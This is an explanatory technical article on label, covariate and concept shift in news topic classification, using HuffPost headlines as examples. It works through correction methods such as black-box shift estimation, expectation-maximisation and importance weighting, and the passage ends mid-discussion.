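# Label shift and covariate shift in news topic classification: telling a changed world from a mistaken classifier

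## What can change between a news article and its topic label

News topic classification is the task of assigning an article to one of a fixed set of topics, such as politics, travel or sports, based on its text. A classifier learns to do this from labeled articles and is then used on later ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. News always shifts to some degree, because new people and events keep appearing in it. When the classifier's answers begin to disagree with the labels, there are four possible explanations: the mix of topics changed, the text changed while editors went on sorting it as before, editors began sorting articles differently, or the labels stored with the articles are wrong. Each calls for a different fix, and the wrong fix can do harm. For example, retraining on wrong labels teaches the classifier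 to repeat the errors.

The American news site HuffPost ran the headline "Simone Biles Is Time Magazine's 2021 Athlete Of The Year". In a copy of the HuffPost data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning datasets, the article is labeled U.S. News. If a classifier trained on older HuffPost articles predicted Sports, that would look reasonable, since Biles is a gymnast and the award is for athletes. But the article's short description is about Biles putting mental and physical health first at the Olympics, which could well make it a national news story. Perhaps neither the classifier nor the label is wrong, if HuffPost used to file such stories under Sports and later stopped.

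The headline comes from the News Category Dataset. Misra (2022), in *News Category Dataset*, describes 210,294 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2022, each with a short description, authors, date, link and one of 42 categories. The category is the section in which HuffPost published the article, taken from the site's archive. Misra dropped categories with fewer than 1,000 articles, so the sizes run from 1,014 (Education) to 35,602 (Politics). About 200,000 of the headlines date from before May 2018 and only about 10,000 from later, because HuffPost stopped maintaining an extensive archive; for work on change over time, Misra recommends 2012 to 2017. Some categories look like duplicates, such as Arts, Arts & Culture and Culture & Arts. Counts differ a little between users (*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) has 209,527 articles).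 The mix of categories differs a great deal between years, and a resampled version in *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) has no Politics headlines for 2012. Researchers still use the dataset to test classifiers on articles newer than their training data. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), for example, trains on 2012 to 2015 and tests on 2016 to 2018.

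### Two ways to split the same distribution

X is an article's text, Y is the topic the labelling rule requires for it, and f(X) is the topic the classifier predicts. The labelling rule is the policy or practice by which editors or annotators assign a topic to a text. The recorded label is the topic stored in the dataset, which usually equals Y but can differ from it. The classifier was trained on data from the old period, P, and is used on data from the new period, Q. P and Q also denote the probability distributions of the two periods, so P(Y) is the old period's topic mix, the share of its articles in each topic, and Q(Y) is the new period's topic mix.

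The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of text and topic. The product rule of probability splits it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the split by text, one draws a text and then asks which topic it has. In the split by topic, one draws a topic from the topic mix and then draws a text from that topic. Both splits give the same probability for any pair of text and topic, but they differ in which part one can imagine holding fixed while the other changes. The usual definitions of shift are based on this difference.

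In label shift, the mix of topics changes (Q(Y) ≠ P(Y)), but the distribution of texts within each topic stays the same (Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y)). For example, an election year brings more politics articles, but they read much like earlier ones.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts changes (Q(X) ≠ P(X)), but the probability of each topic given the text stays the same (Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X)). A covariate is an input variable, here the article's text. For example, new names and slang appear in the news, but editors would still give any particular article the same topic as before.

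In concept shift, the same text now gets a different topic label for a reason other than a new topic mix, so Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). For example, HuffPost decided in 2015 to file Donald Trump's campaign under Entertainment. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives an example from translation, where professional translators follow slightly different conventions and so produce different correct translations of the same sentence.

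The proviso about the topic mix is needed because label shift can also change P(Y|X). Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that where classes overlap, the most common class among similar items depends on how common each class is overall. A change in class proportions can therefore change which class is most common among those items, even if P(X|Y) stays the same. Without the proviso, a rise in political coverage during an election season would count as a change of concept.

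A new topic mix does not prove label shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes products a and b in equal numbers, with a tenth of each defective. The factory then halves product a's defect rate. If X is the product and Y is whether it is defective, this directly changes only P(Y|X), and only for product a. But the overall share of defects falls from 10% to 7.5%, and product a's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) change too. The same thing happens when editors move a large running story to another section. The receiving section grows and its typical text changes. Someone who checks only the section totals will see what looks like label shift.

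Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie the choice of split to cause and effect. They allow covariate shift where the inputs determine the class, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. News fits neither case well, because an editor who reads a finished article and picks a section goes from text to topic, while a politics desk that commissions a politics story goes from topic to text, and one website can do both. Webb and colleagues doubt the causal condition in general, since in many real tasks some inputs influence the class and others result from it. That doubt seems right for news, so it is safer to treat both kinds of shift as possible.

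Covariate shift and label shift can also happen together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of a split change at once, which they considered rarer and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to think such cases are rare. A decade of headlines, with new subjects arriving and sections opening and closing, seems to fit Souza and colleagues' view better. One compromise is factorizable joint shift, which covers both covariate and label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that it arises when one follows the other.

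### The same names for different things

Other papers use these terms in different senses. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that authors used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. For example, several of the definitions of covariate shift they quote require P(Y|X) to stay fixed, but another defines covariate shift by a change in P(Y|X). They proposed calling any difference between the two joint distributions "dataset shift" and keeping the narrower names for the narrower cases.

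"Label shift" is the most confusing term. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of research on language processing, uses it when P(Y|X) changes but P(X) stays the same, and uses "full shift" when both change. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. By this definition, a change in HuffPost's filing policy is label shift and an election-year surge of politics articles is not, the opposite of the strict usage in both cases. "Prior probability shift" also has conflicting definitions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* lists it, along with "target shift", as a synonym for label shift in the strict sense, whereas Webb and colleagues report it as a common name for any change in P(Y|X).

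"Concept drift" is used even more loosely. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) define it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. They chose this definition over narrower ones they knew of because a growing number of publications used it. Webb and colleagues define it just as broadly. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "concept drift" as another name for concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and defines label shift strictly. So a paper that reports concept drift in a news stream may have found that editors changed which articles belong in each section, or only that there was more politics news than usual.

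The equation, in particular the factor the author holds fixed, is a more reliable guide to which shift is meant than the name. The strict sense of label shift is worth keeping because it identifies a case that has its own fix. If the number of politics articles doubles but they read as before, what the classifier learned about how they read still holds, and only its estimate of how common they are needs adjusting. If editors have changed which articles count as Politics and which as Entertainment, part of what the classifier learned about the topics themselves is out of date.

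### Four answers for one article

Shifts are properties of whole collections of articles. To locate the error for a single article, such as the Biles headline, we need to compare four answers: the classifier's prediction, the topic under the old labelling rule, the topic under the current rule, and the recorded label. The table shows each combination of topics under the two rules that a single fault would produce.

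| Prediction | Topic under the old rule | Topic under the current rule | Recorded label | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Sports | U.S. News | U.S. News | The rule moved |
| Sports | U.S. News | U.S. News | U.S. News | The classifier is wrong |
| Sports | Sports | Sports | U.S. News | The record is wrong |

All three rows have the same prediction and the same recorded label, which are the only two of these columns available to a user of the dataset. The diagnoses differ only in the two middle columns.

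If the rule for assigning labels has changed, the classifier has applied the standard it learned, and the recorded label is correct by the current one. Neither label is a mistake, though the classifier does need updating. If the classifier is wrong, its label fails by both standards, and it might have mislabeled the same headline in the old period too. If the recorded label is wrong, an accuracy score will count the classifier's correct answer as an error. HuffPost complicates this last case because its label is by definition the section in which the article was published, so it is nearly always true as a statement of where the article appeared. It can be wrong only as a statement of where the article belonged, which presupposes a rule that the editor departed from.

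The four answers can agree and differ in fifteen patterns, and in ten of them the prediction differs from the record. The table shows the three of these ten that have a single fault. The other seven combine faults, as when the rule changes and somebody also misfiles the article. Faults can also occur when the prediction and the record agree. For example, the current rule may put a story in U.S. News while the person filing it still follows the old rule and records it as Sports. If the classifier also predicts Sports, the prediction is scored as correct, although both it and the record are wrong by the current rule.

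The table also assumes that a rule gives each text only one label, which is doubtful for headlines. In a 2018 version of the dataset on Hugging Face, "Irish Voters Set To Liberalize Abortion Laws In Landslide, Exit Poll Signals" is labeled World News, while "Ireland Votes To Repeal Abortion Amendment In Landslide Referendum", dated a day later, is labeled Politics. The rule is unlikely to have changed in a day. It may permit either section, or the choice may have depended on which desk handled the story, which a headline does not show. Where a rule permits two topics, its column in the table should contain both, and predicting either is not an error.

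Ambiguity of this kind is also why label shift has no row of its own. On 26 May 2018 HuffPost published "Jim Carrey Blasts 'Castrato' Adam Schiff And Democrats In New Artwork" under Entertainment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headline like this is one and a half times as typical of Entertainment as of Politics. If the two sections are equally large, the odds are 3 to 2 for Entertainment, a probability of 60%. Suppose Politics then grows to three times the size of Entertainment, while the mix of texts within each section and editors' decisions about where articles go stay the same. The odds become 3 to 6, so the probability of Entertainment drops to one third and the best guess becomes Politics.

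For this headline, the new best guess is worse. The recorded label is Entertainment, and if both rules agree with it, a classifier that still assumes the old mix gets the article right, while one corrected for the new mix gets it wrong. The correction improves accuracy across similar headlines as a whole, because two thirds of them now belong to Politics. The remedy for label shift therefore has to be judged on a collection of articles, whereas each row of the table is a verdict on one article.

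When an article's text fully determines its topic, a change in how common each topic is does not change the probability of the topic given the text. That probability is 0 or 1 and stays the same as long as the new period contains no topic that the old one lacked. For example, a headline that could only be about a football match keeps its label however common sports news becomes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that when labels are deterministic in this way, data that satisfy label shift also satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

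Covariate shift has no row either, for a similar reason. It changes which texts arrive but not the correct topic for each one. Both kinds of shift still change how often an article lands in the row where the classifier is wrong. Covariate shift brings in more texts of a kind that was too rare in the training data for the classifier to learn, and after label shift the classifier relies on outdated topic frequencies when a text is ambiguous.

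## First explanation: the mix of topics changed

The first explanation is label shift, as when an election brings more politics stories that read much like earlier ones. Part of its appeal is that, with 42 sections, the difference between the two periods comes down to 42 shares rather than a whole new distribution of texts. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate such shares from unlabeled data and correct a classifier's outputs without retraining it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, it finds pneumonia in 5% of patients, because more people are ill but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. *Label Shift Estimation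 With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives an example closer to news, in which the shares of social media posts in each category change with trending topics.

### Correcting a probability for a new mix

Bayes' rule holds in both periods:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of topic y for text x in the old period, which is what the classifier learned to estimate. Under label shift, q(x|y) = p(x|y). Solving the first equation for p(x|y) and putting the result into the second gives

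q(y|x) = p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x)

The last factor is the same for every topic, so it has no effect on how the topics compare. That leaves

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, multiply the classifier's probability for each topic by that topic's weight, q(y)/p(y), which is how much more common the topic has become. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

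Suppose a site has only two topics, and headlines about a celebrity attacking a politician make up 2% of Politics and 5% of Entertainment. In the old period, Politics is 20% of the mix, so the probability that such a headline belongs to Politics is 0.2 × 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 9%. In the new period, Politics is 80% of the mix. Its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the weight of Entertainment is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds in favor of Politics rise 16-fold, from 1 to 10 up to 16 to 10. The probability of Politics is now 62%, and the best guess changes from Entertainment to Politics.

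### Estimating the new mix from the classifier's errors

The correction needs the new topic mix, which is unknown when the new articles have no labels. The obvious estimate is to run the classifier on them and count its predictions, but this count inherits the classifier's errors. Suppose that the classifier recognises 90% of politics articles and 80% of entertainment articles:

| | Politics articles | Entertainment articles |
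|---|---|---|
| Predicted Politics | 90% | 20% |
| Predicted Entertainment | 10% | 80% |

If the two topics are equally common, the classifier predicts Politics for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of articles, which is five points above the true share.

Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, uses the table of errors to undo this distortion. It starts by splitting the labeled articles from the old period into two halves. One half trains the classifier, and the other half supplies the confusion matrix, as in the table above. Next, the classifier runs on the new articles, and one records the share of each predicted topic. The third step is to solve for the mix of true topics that would produce those shares:

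q(f(X) = i) = Σⱼ p(f(X) = i | Y = j) × q(Y = j)

There is one such equation for each predicted topic i, and the sum runs over the true topics j. Label shift allows the equations to combine quantities from both periods. The classifier's predictions depend only on the text, so if the text within each topic stays the same, the classifier confuses topics at the same rates as before.

Suppose the classifier now predicts Politics for 69% of the new articles. If s is the true share of Politics, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.69, so s = 0.49/0.7 = 70%. Although the predicted share is within one point of the true share in the new period, comparing predictions across the two periods would show a rise of 14 points, from 55% to 69%, when the true rise was 20 points, from 50% to 70%.

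The last step uses the new mix to correct the classifier's predictions. The weights here are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for Politics and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for Entertainment. Saerens and colleagues put the weights into the Bayes correction without changing the classifier. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain it on the old articles, counting each politics article 1.4 times and each entertainment article 0.6 times. Sampling error can make a rare topic's weight negative, in which case they set it to zero.

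Epidemiologists used the confusion-matrix estimate in 1966, before it was used in machine learning. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues described it as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues, who learned of the 1966 use after submitting their paper, proved that under three conditions the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate.

The first condition is label shift, that P(X|Y) stays fixed. The second is that every topic in the new period also occurs in the old one. If a site opens a new section, the equations have no column for it, and its articles are spread over the old topics. The third is that the confusion matrix is invertible, so the equations have only one solution. This fails if the classifier cannot tell two topics apart at all, which could easily happen with HuffPost's Arts and Culture & Arts. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such topics, or using the classifier's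 probabilities instead of its single best guesses.

The estimate can also be unreliable when the matrix is barely invertible. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it. The example above divides by 0.7, the difference between 90% and 20%, so a one-point error in the predicted share becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the estimate. If the classifier predicted Politics for 55% of politics articles and 45% of entertainment articles, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same one-point error would become a ten-point error.

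Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error in the weights. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion as the numbers of held-out labeled articles and new unlabeled articles grow. It is larger when the mix has changed a lot, when there are many topics, and above all when the confusion matrix is close to non-invertible. Rare topics make this worse, because even for a perfect classifier the bound depends on the share of the rarest topic. In HuffPost that is Education, with about 0.5% of headlines. The bound then applies only with around 60 million held-out articles, and even 42 sections of equal size would need about two million. BBSE may well work with far fewer, since the bound is a worst case, but with a dataset of 210,000 headlines the theorem gives no guarantee for all 42 shares at once.

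Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), which they resampled to change the class shares. To test whether BBSE could detect a shift, they removed some of the images of the digit 5 from the training and validation data and compared the classifier's predictions on validation and test images. With half of the 5s removed, this comparison detected the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images themselves. The error in BBSE's estimated weights fell faster with more data than that of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. Classifiers retrained with the weights were also more accurate. But resampling by class guarantees that label shift holds, so these results show that BBSE works when its main assumption is true, but not how often that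 assumption is true for news.

### Expectation-maximisation

BBSE in its basic form uses only the classifier's best guess for each article. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that also uses the classifier's probabilities. It is based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating something when part of the data is hidden, in this case the true topics of the new articles. The method starts by assuming that the mix has not changed. It applies the Bayes correction to every new article using the current estimate of the mix, then averages the corrected probabilities over all the articles to get the next estimate. It repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing. Each round makes the new articles more probable under the estimated mix, until the method reaches a peak, which in principle may not be the highest one.

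In the two-topic example, the two topics had equal shares in the old period, so an article that the classifier calls Politics is Politics with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. An article that it calls Entertainment is Politics with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. In the new period, the classifier calls 69% of articles Politics and 31% Entertainment, so the average probability of Politics is 60%. Correcting all the probabilities for a 60% share raises the average to 65%, and the next round raises it to 67%. The estimates settle at 70%, the same answer as BBSE.

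The methods agree because they are closely related. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that BBSE is roughly equivalent to the EM approach with one particular, coarse way of turning predictions into probabilities. In the example, every article predicted as Politics gets the same probability, 82%, whether the classifier was nearly certain or almost undecided. Garg, Wu and colleagues attribute BBSE's larger errors to this loss of information.

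Because EM uses the classifier's probabilities, they have to be right. A classifier is calibrated if, of the articles it gives an 80% chance of being Politics, 80% really are Politics. Many modern classifiers are overconfident. If the classifier above gave 99% and 1% instead of 82% and 11%, EM would settle at 55% for Politics on new articles with an unchanged, even mix, which would wrongly suggest that the share of Politics had risen. Garg, Wu and colleagues list calibration and an invertible confusion matrix among the conditions under which the method converges to the truth. According to Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities of all the topics must be correct together, not just the probability of the top one.

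The held-out articles that BBSE needs for its confusion matrix can also be used to calibrate the classifier, so this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) use them this way in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. Zhang and colleagues report that EM with this kind of calibration consistently beats both BBSE and a regularised version of BBSE that restrains extreme estimates.

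Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes and tested them on other mixes. On an artificial dataset where one class had fallen to 10%, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got using the true shares. On medical records of diabetes, with one class at 20%, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. When the mix had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore recommend correcting only after a statistical test has found that the mix changed.

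Zhang and colleagues' own method depends less on the exact probabilities, because only the best guess for each article has to be right. It first counts the predicted topics of the articles about which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, uses the mix counted so far to apply the Bayes correction to each article, and adds the new best guess to the count. The method beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they did not test it on text.

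### Tests on reviews and news

Estimating the share of articles in each topic, rather than the topic of each article, is called quantification. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested six quantification methods, including simple counting, EM and the two-class form of BBSE, on Amazon reviews of books and electronics sorted into positive and negative. All six used logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives fairly well-calibrated probabilities, with 5,000 training reviews and test samples of 500.

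When González and colleagues changed only the share of positive reviews, the corrections worked well. When that share changed by 50 percentage points, simple counting was off by about 17 points on average, BBSE by about 9 and EM by less than 3. BBSE's average error was higher partly because in some training sets one class made up only 2% of the reviews, too few to measure how often the classifier recognised it. González and colleagues say BBSE would have been about as good as the better methods without such extreme cases.

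News has many more than two topics, and EM performs much worse with many topics than with two. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested EM on RCV1-v2, a collection of Reuters news stories from 1996 and 1997. The mix of topics in the collection hardly changes over time, so they created shifts by drawing training and test sets of 1,000 stories each with random topic shares. They compared EM's estimate of the mix with simple counting, averaging the results over four kinds of calibrated classifier. With two classes (one topic against all the others), EM cut the error by 44%. It increased the error by 13% with five topics, 50% with ten, and 251% with all 37. With ten or more topics, EM also made the probabilities for individual stories less accurate. Without calibration, EM made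 the results worse even with two classes.

The small training sets are one likely reason EM did so badly here despite being called "hard to beat", since 1,000 stories spread over 37 topics leave about 27 per topic. Calibration may be another. Esuli and colleagues calibrated each topic's score separately, which does not ensure that the probabilities are correct across all topics jointly, as EM requires. HuffPost offers far more training data, so EM might do better there. Still, the Reuters study is the closest of these tests to news topic classification, and it recommends EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large.

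Sorting headlines into Politics and everything else would follow this advice, but label shift might not hold for these two groups even if it holds for the 42 sections. If travel stories become rarer and business stories more common, the typical text of "everything else" changes even though the typical text of each section stays the same. Esuli and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-class tests by drawing the other stories at random from the same pool for both training and testing. Merging Arts with Culture & Arts is safer because their text is presumably similar.

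The choice of training articles can also break the label shift assumption. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which articles people should label, such as those the classifier is least certain about. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, found that EM failed to improve the probabilities on RCV1-v2 after such a selection. They traced the failure to the algorithm's choice of articles rather than to the size of the change in topic mix. The politics articles chosen this way are not typical of politics articles in general, so P(X|Y) differs between the training and test sets even if the news itself has not changed.

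### When the stories within a topic change too

The main objection to assuming label shift is that events that change the amount of news about a topic usually also change its content. An election brings new candidates, slogans and scandals, and it brings politics into the entertainment pages. In the two-topic example, suppose that the mix stays even but that entertainment stories now mention politicians so often that the classifier recognises only 52% of them instead of 80%. It then predicts Politics for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 48% = 69% of articles. This is the same 69% as before, so BBSE again estimates that Politics has grown to 70%, although its share is still 50%. The correction then moves even more entertainment stories into Politics.

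González and colleagues found this kind of failure with product reviews. They trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews, with half of the reviews positive in both cases. The share of positive reviews had not changed, but EM's estimate was off by 20 points on average. Averaging the classifier's uncorrected probabilities gave the smallest error, 6.5 points. When the share of positive reviews changed along with the kind of product, EM and a version of BBSE that uses probabilities were generally better. A correction can therefore still be worth making when both the text and the share change, but it is risky when only the text has changed.

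Another of their experiments more closely resembles news coverage during an election. They changed the share of positive reviews only by adding or removing positive book reviews, much as Politics might grow only through campaign stories. The methods that correct for a new mix became less accurate. Simple counting became more accurate, but only because two errors happened to partly cancel out.

One reply is to divide the topics more finely. Alaíz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2011), in *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier*, assume that each class consists of hidden subclasses and that only the shares of these subclasses change. Politics might consist of campaign stories, court rulings and foreign policy, each of which reads as it did before. An election then changes the typical politics story only by making campaign stories more common, and their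 method can estimate the new shares from unlabeled data. This handles growth in a familiar kind of story, but not the arrival of a new kind, because no existing subclass represents it.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) instead lets the probability of each class depend on some of the input features, and lets that relationship change between periods. It also uses EM to estimate the change without new labels. For news, this could cover a year in which stories that mention celebrities become more likely to be about politics while the overall share of Politics stays the same. On medical records, the method most clearly outperformed ordinary label-shift methods in cases like this, where the overall class shares had not changed.

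The most practical reply is that the label shift assumption only needs to be roughly true. In *RLSbench* (2023), Garg, Erickson and colleagues, including Lipton and Smola, accept that real data usually violate it to some degree. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of positive tests changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. They define relaxed label shift, in which the class shares can change by any amount but the distribution of inputs within each class can change only a little. In symbols, the distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) is at most a small number ε for every class y. They add that ε is hard to check in practice, and they did not measure it in their own data.

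RLSbench combines 14 datasets of images, tables and text whose inputs already differ between sources, such as hospitals or years. It resamples the test data to change the class shares as well, producing 560 pairs of training and test distributions. It then compares 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabeled new data to adapt a classifier, on these pairs. Most of the methods helped when the class shares stayed about the same, but did worse than no adaptation when the shares changed a lot.

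Garg, Erickson and colleagues then added two steps. During training, they balanced the classes, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the new data. After training, they estimated the new class shares with label-shift methods and applied the Bayes correction, even though the assumption behind it was false. Together, the two steps often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the class shares changed a lot, and they changed accuracy by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same.

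On text, the simplest approach worked best overall. It trains an ordinary classifier on the old data and then corrects it for the new shares. This is a reason to try the correction on news before anything more elaborate. But the text in RLSbench comes from a single dataset for detecting toxic comments, a much simpler task than sorting headlines into 42 sections. The results also don't show how much the stories within a topic can change before the correction does more harm than good. Garg, Erickson and colleagues found that how well the estimates work depends on how the inputs within each class change, but they leave a mathematical account of this to future work.

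## Second explanation: the text changed and the labels did not

The second explanation is covariate shift. The text of the news has changed, but an editor from the old period would give each new article the same topic as today's editor does, so the classifier is wrong whenever it picks a different one.

An invented headline from spring 2020 might read "Corona Patients Fill Intensive Care Wards As Schools Close". Before 2020, "Corona" in an American headline usually meant the beer, so a classifier trained on older headlines may have learned to connect the word with food and drink. An editor from 2015 would not have heard of the disease, but could still tell from the patients and the intensive care wards that this is a health story.

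Covariate shift is therefore a claim about the full text. The usual topic of the word "Corona" changed from drink to health, so a classifier that reacted only to that word would face what looks like concept shift, even though editors had not changed how they assigned topics. A headline that has the same wording in both periods but a different meaning is a separate problem, which falls under the third explanation.

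News is especially prone to this kind of change. D'hondt, Verberne and colleagues (2014) observe in *Dealing with temporal variation in patent categorization* that news categories usually stay the same over time while their content changes very fast, because a story has to differ from yesterday's to count as news. They studied 360,000 patent abstracts from 1981 to 2004, where the change is slower but easy to see. A typical telephone patent from the 1970s might describe an answering machine with a cassette deck, while one from 2012 might describe a smartphone with a touch screen.

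D'hondt and colleagues found that training on the most recent patents worked better than ignoring dates, and that adding older patents to the recent ones did no harm. The second finding fits covariate shift better than a changed labelling rule, because labels from an outdated rule should mislead the classifier. It isn't proof, since the recent patents may have outweighed a few outdated labels.

### A month of Olympics

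An influential list of the ways in which a news stream can change comes from Forman (2006), in *Tackling concept drift by temporal inductive transfer*. Salles, Cardoso and colleagues (2011), in *Tackling Temporal Effects in Automatic Document Classification*, credit Forman with the first analysis of these patterns. The list has three types, which Kumar, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Comparison of Active Learning Strategies for Handling Temporal Drift*, define as follows:

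- Shifting class distribution: only the share of articles in each class changes (label shift).
- Shifting subclass distribution: a class consists of several themes, which nobody may have identified, and the shares of those themes change.
- Fickle concept drift: the correct label for the same article changes (concept shift).

During the Olympics, the mix of subclasses within Sports shifts. Suppose Olympic stories normally make up 10% of Sports, but 55% during the Games. This changes P(X|Y), so label shift fails, even if every swimming story and every football story reads as it always did. But editors still file a story about a swimming final under Sports, so P(Y|X) is unchanged and covariate shift holds.

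If the classifier is worse at recognising Olympic stories than other sports stories, BBSE will underestimate the share of Sports during the Games, just as it overestimated the share of Politics when entertainment stories began to mention politicians.

The covariate shift assumption can also fail for ambiguous headlines. If stories about gymnasts at the White House are split evenly between Sports and Politics, and the sports desk alone then triples its output of them, the probability that such a story is labeled Sports rises from a half to three quarters.

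The Olympics also recur, which matters for the choice of remedy. D'hondt and colleagues regard recurring themes as the feature that distinguishes news from other text classification. For example, words such as "pope" and "vatican" strongly indicated international news when Benedict XVI resigned in 2013, lost their importance as coverage declined, and regained it as the conclave approached. A classifier that discards articles because of their age loses what it learned about such themes.

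Forman's own method keeps that knowledge. As Salles and colleagues describe it, the method adds the earliest classifier's prediction to each article as an extra feature, trains the next period's classifier on the enlarged articles, and repeats this for each period up to the present. Forman tested it on Reuters stories in four categories, with labels for only a fraction of each day's stories. According to D'hondt and colleagues, the extra features clearly helped when people had checked the older labels by hand, but with real predictions the features could not make up for the very small daily training sets.

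### Weighting old articles to resemble new ones

Importance weighting selects old articles by their resemblance to new ones instead of by their age. Let the loss be a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, for example 1 for a wrong topic and 0 for the right one. The average loss in the new period is

E_Q[loss] = Σₓ q(x) Σ_y q(y|x) × loss(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, q(y|x) = p(y|x). Substituting this, then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

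E_Q[loss] = Σₓ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) × Σ_y p(y|x) × loss(f(x), y) = E_P[w(x) × loss]

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight, which is how much more common a text is in the new period than in the old. The right-hand side is an average over old articles, which have labels. The new articles are needed only to find the weights, and for that they need no labels.

In the Olympic example, ordinary sports stories fall from 90% to 45% of Sports, so each has a weight of 0.5. Olympic stories rise from 10% to 55%, so each has a weight of 5.5. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary sports stories and 35% of Olympic ones. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.1 × 5.5 × 35% = 21.5%, which is the error during the Games, computed from old labels alone. The same weights can also help choose between classifiers. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that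 cross-validation, the usual way of comparing models on held-out data, is biased under covariate shift, and that weighting the held-out errors corrects the bias.

Themes like "Olympic" are rarely marked in the data, and estimating the probability of every possible headline is hopeless. A domain classifier avoids both problems. One pools old and new articles, forgets their topics, and trains a classifier to tell which period each came from. Let d(x) be its probability that text x is new. With n_P old and n_Q new articles in the pool, Bayes' rule gives

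d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = n_Q q(x) / (n_P p(x))

and therefore

w(x) = (n_P / n_Q) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

Suppose the pool has 9,000 old and 1,000 new sports headlines, of which 900 old and 550 new ones are about the Olympics. A good domain classifier then gives an Olympic headline a 38% chance of being new. The odds of being new are 550/900, and multiplying them by 9,000/1,000 recovers the weight of 5.5. The multiplication is necessary because new headlines are only a tenth of the pool, so even a text equally common in both periods has a 10% chance of being new.

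Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, likewise avoid modelling either the old or the new input distribution, and they treat the whole learning problem as a single optimisation.

On news, the domain classifier's weakness is that it picks up any difference between the periods, even one unrelated to topic. If a site starts putting the year in its headlines, the domain classifier can tell old articles from new ones almost perfectly, and nearly all the old articles get weights close to zero. They then add little to training, even though the topics are no harder to predict.

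### When the weights change what a classifier learns

The weights can be used to train the classifier as well as to measure its error. Training then minimises the weighted loss on the old articles, so those that resemble new ones count for more. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data this helps only if the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to represent the true P(Y|X) everywhere. If the model can represent it, unweighted training is better.

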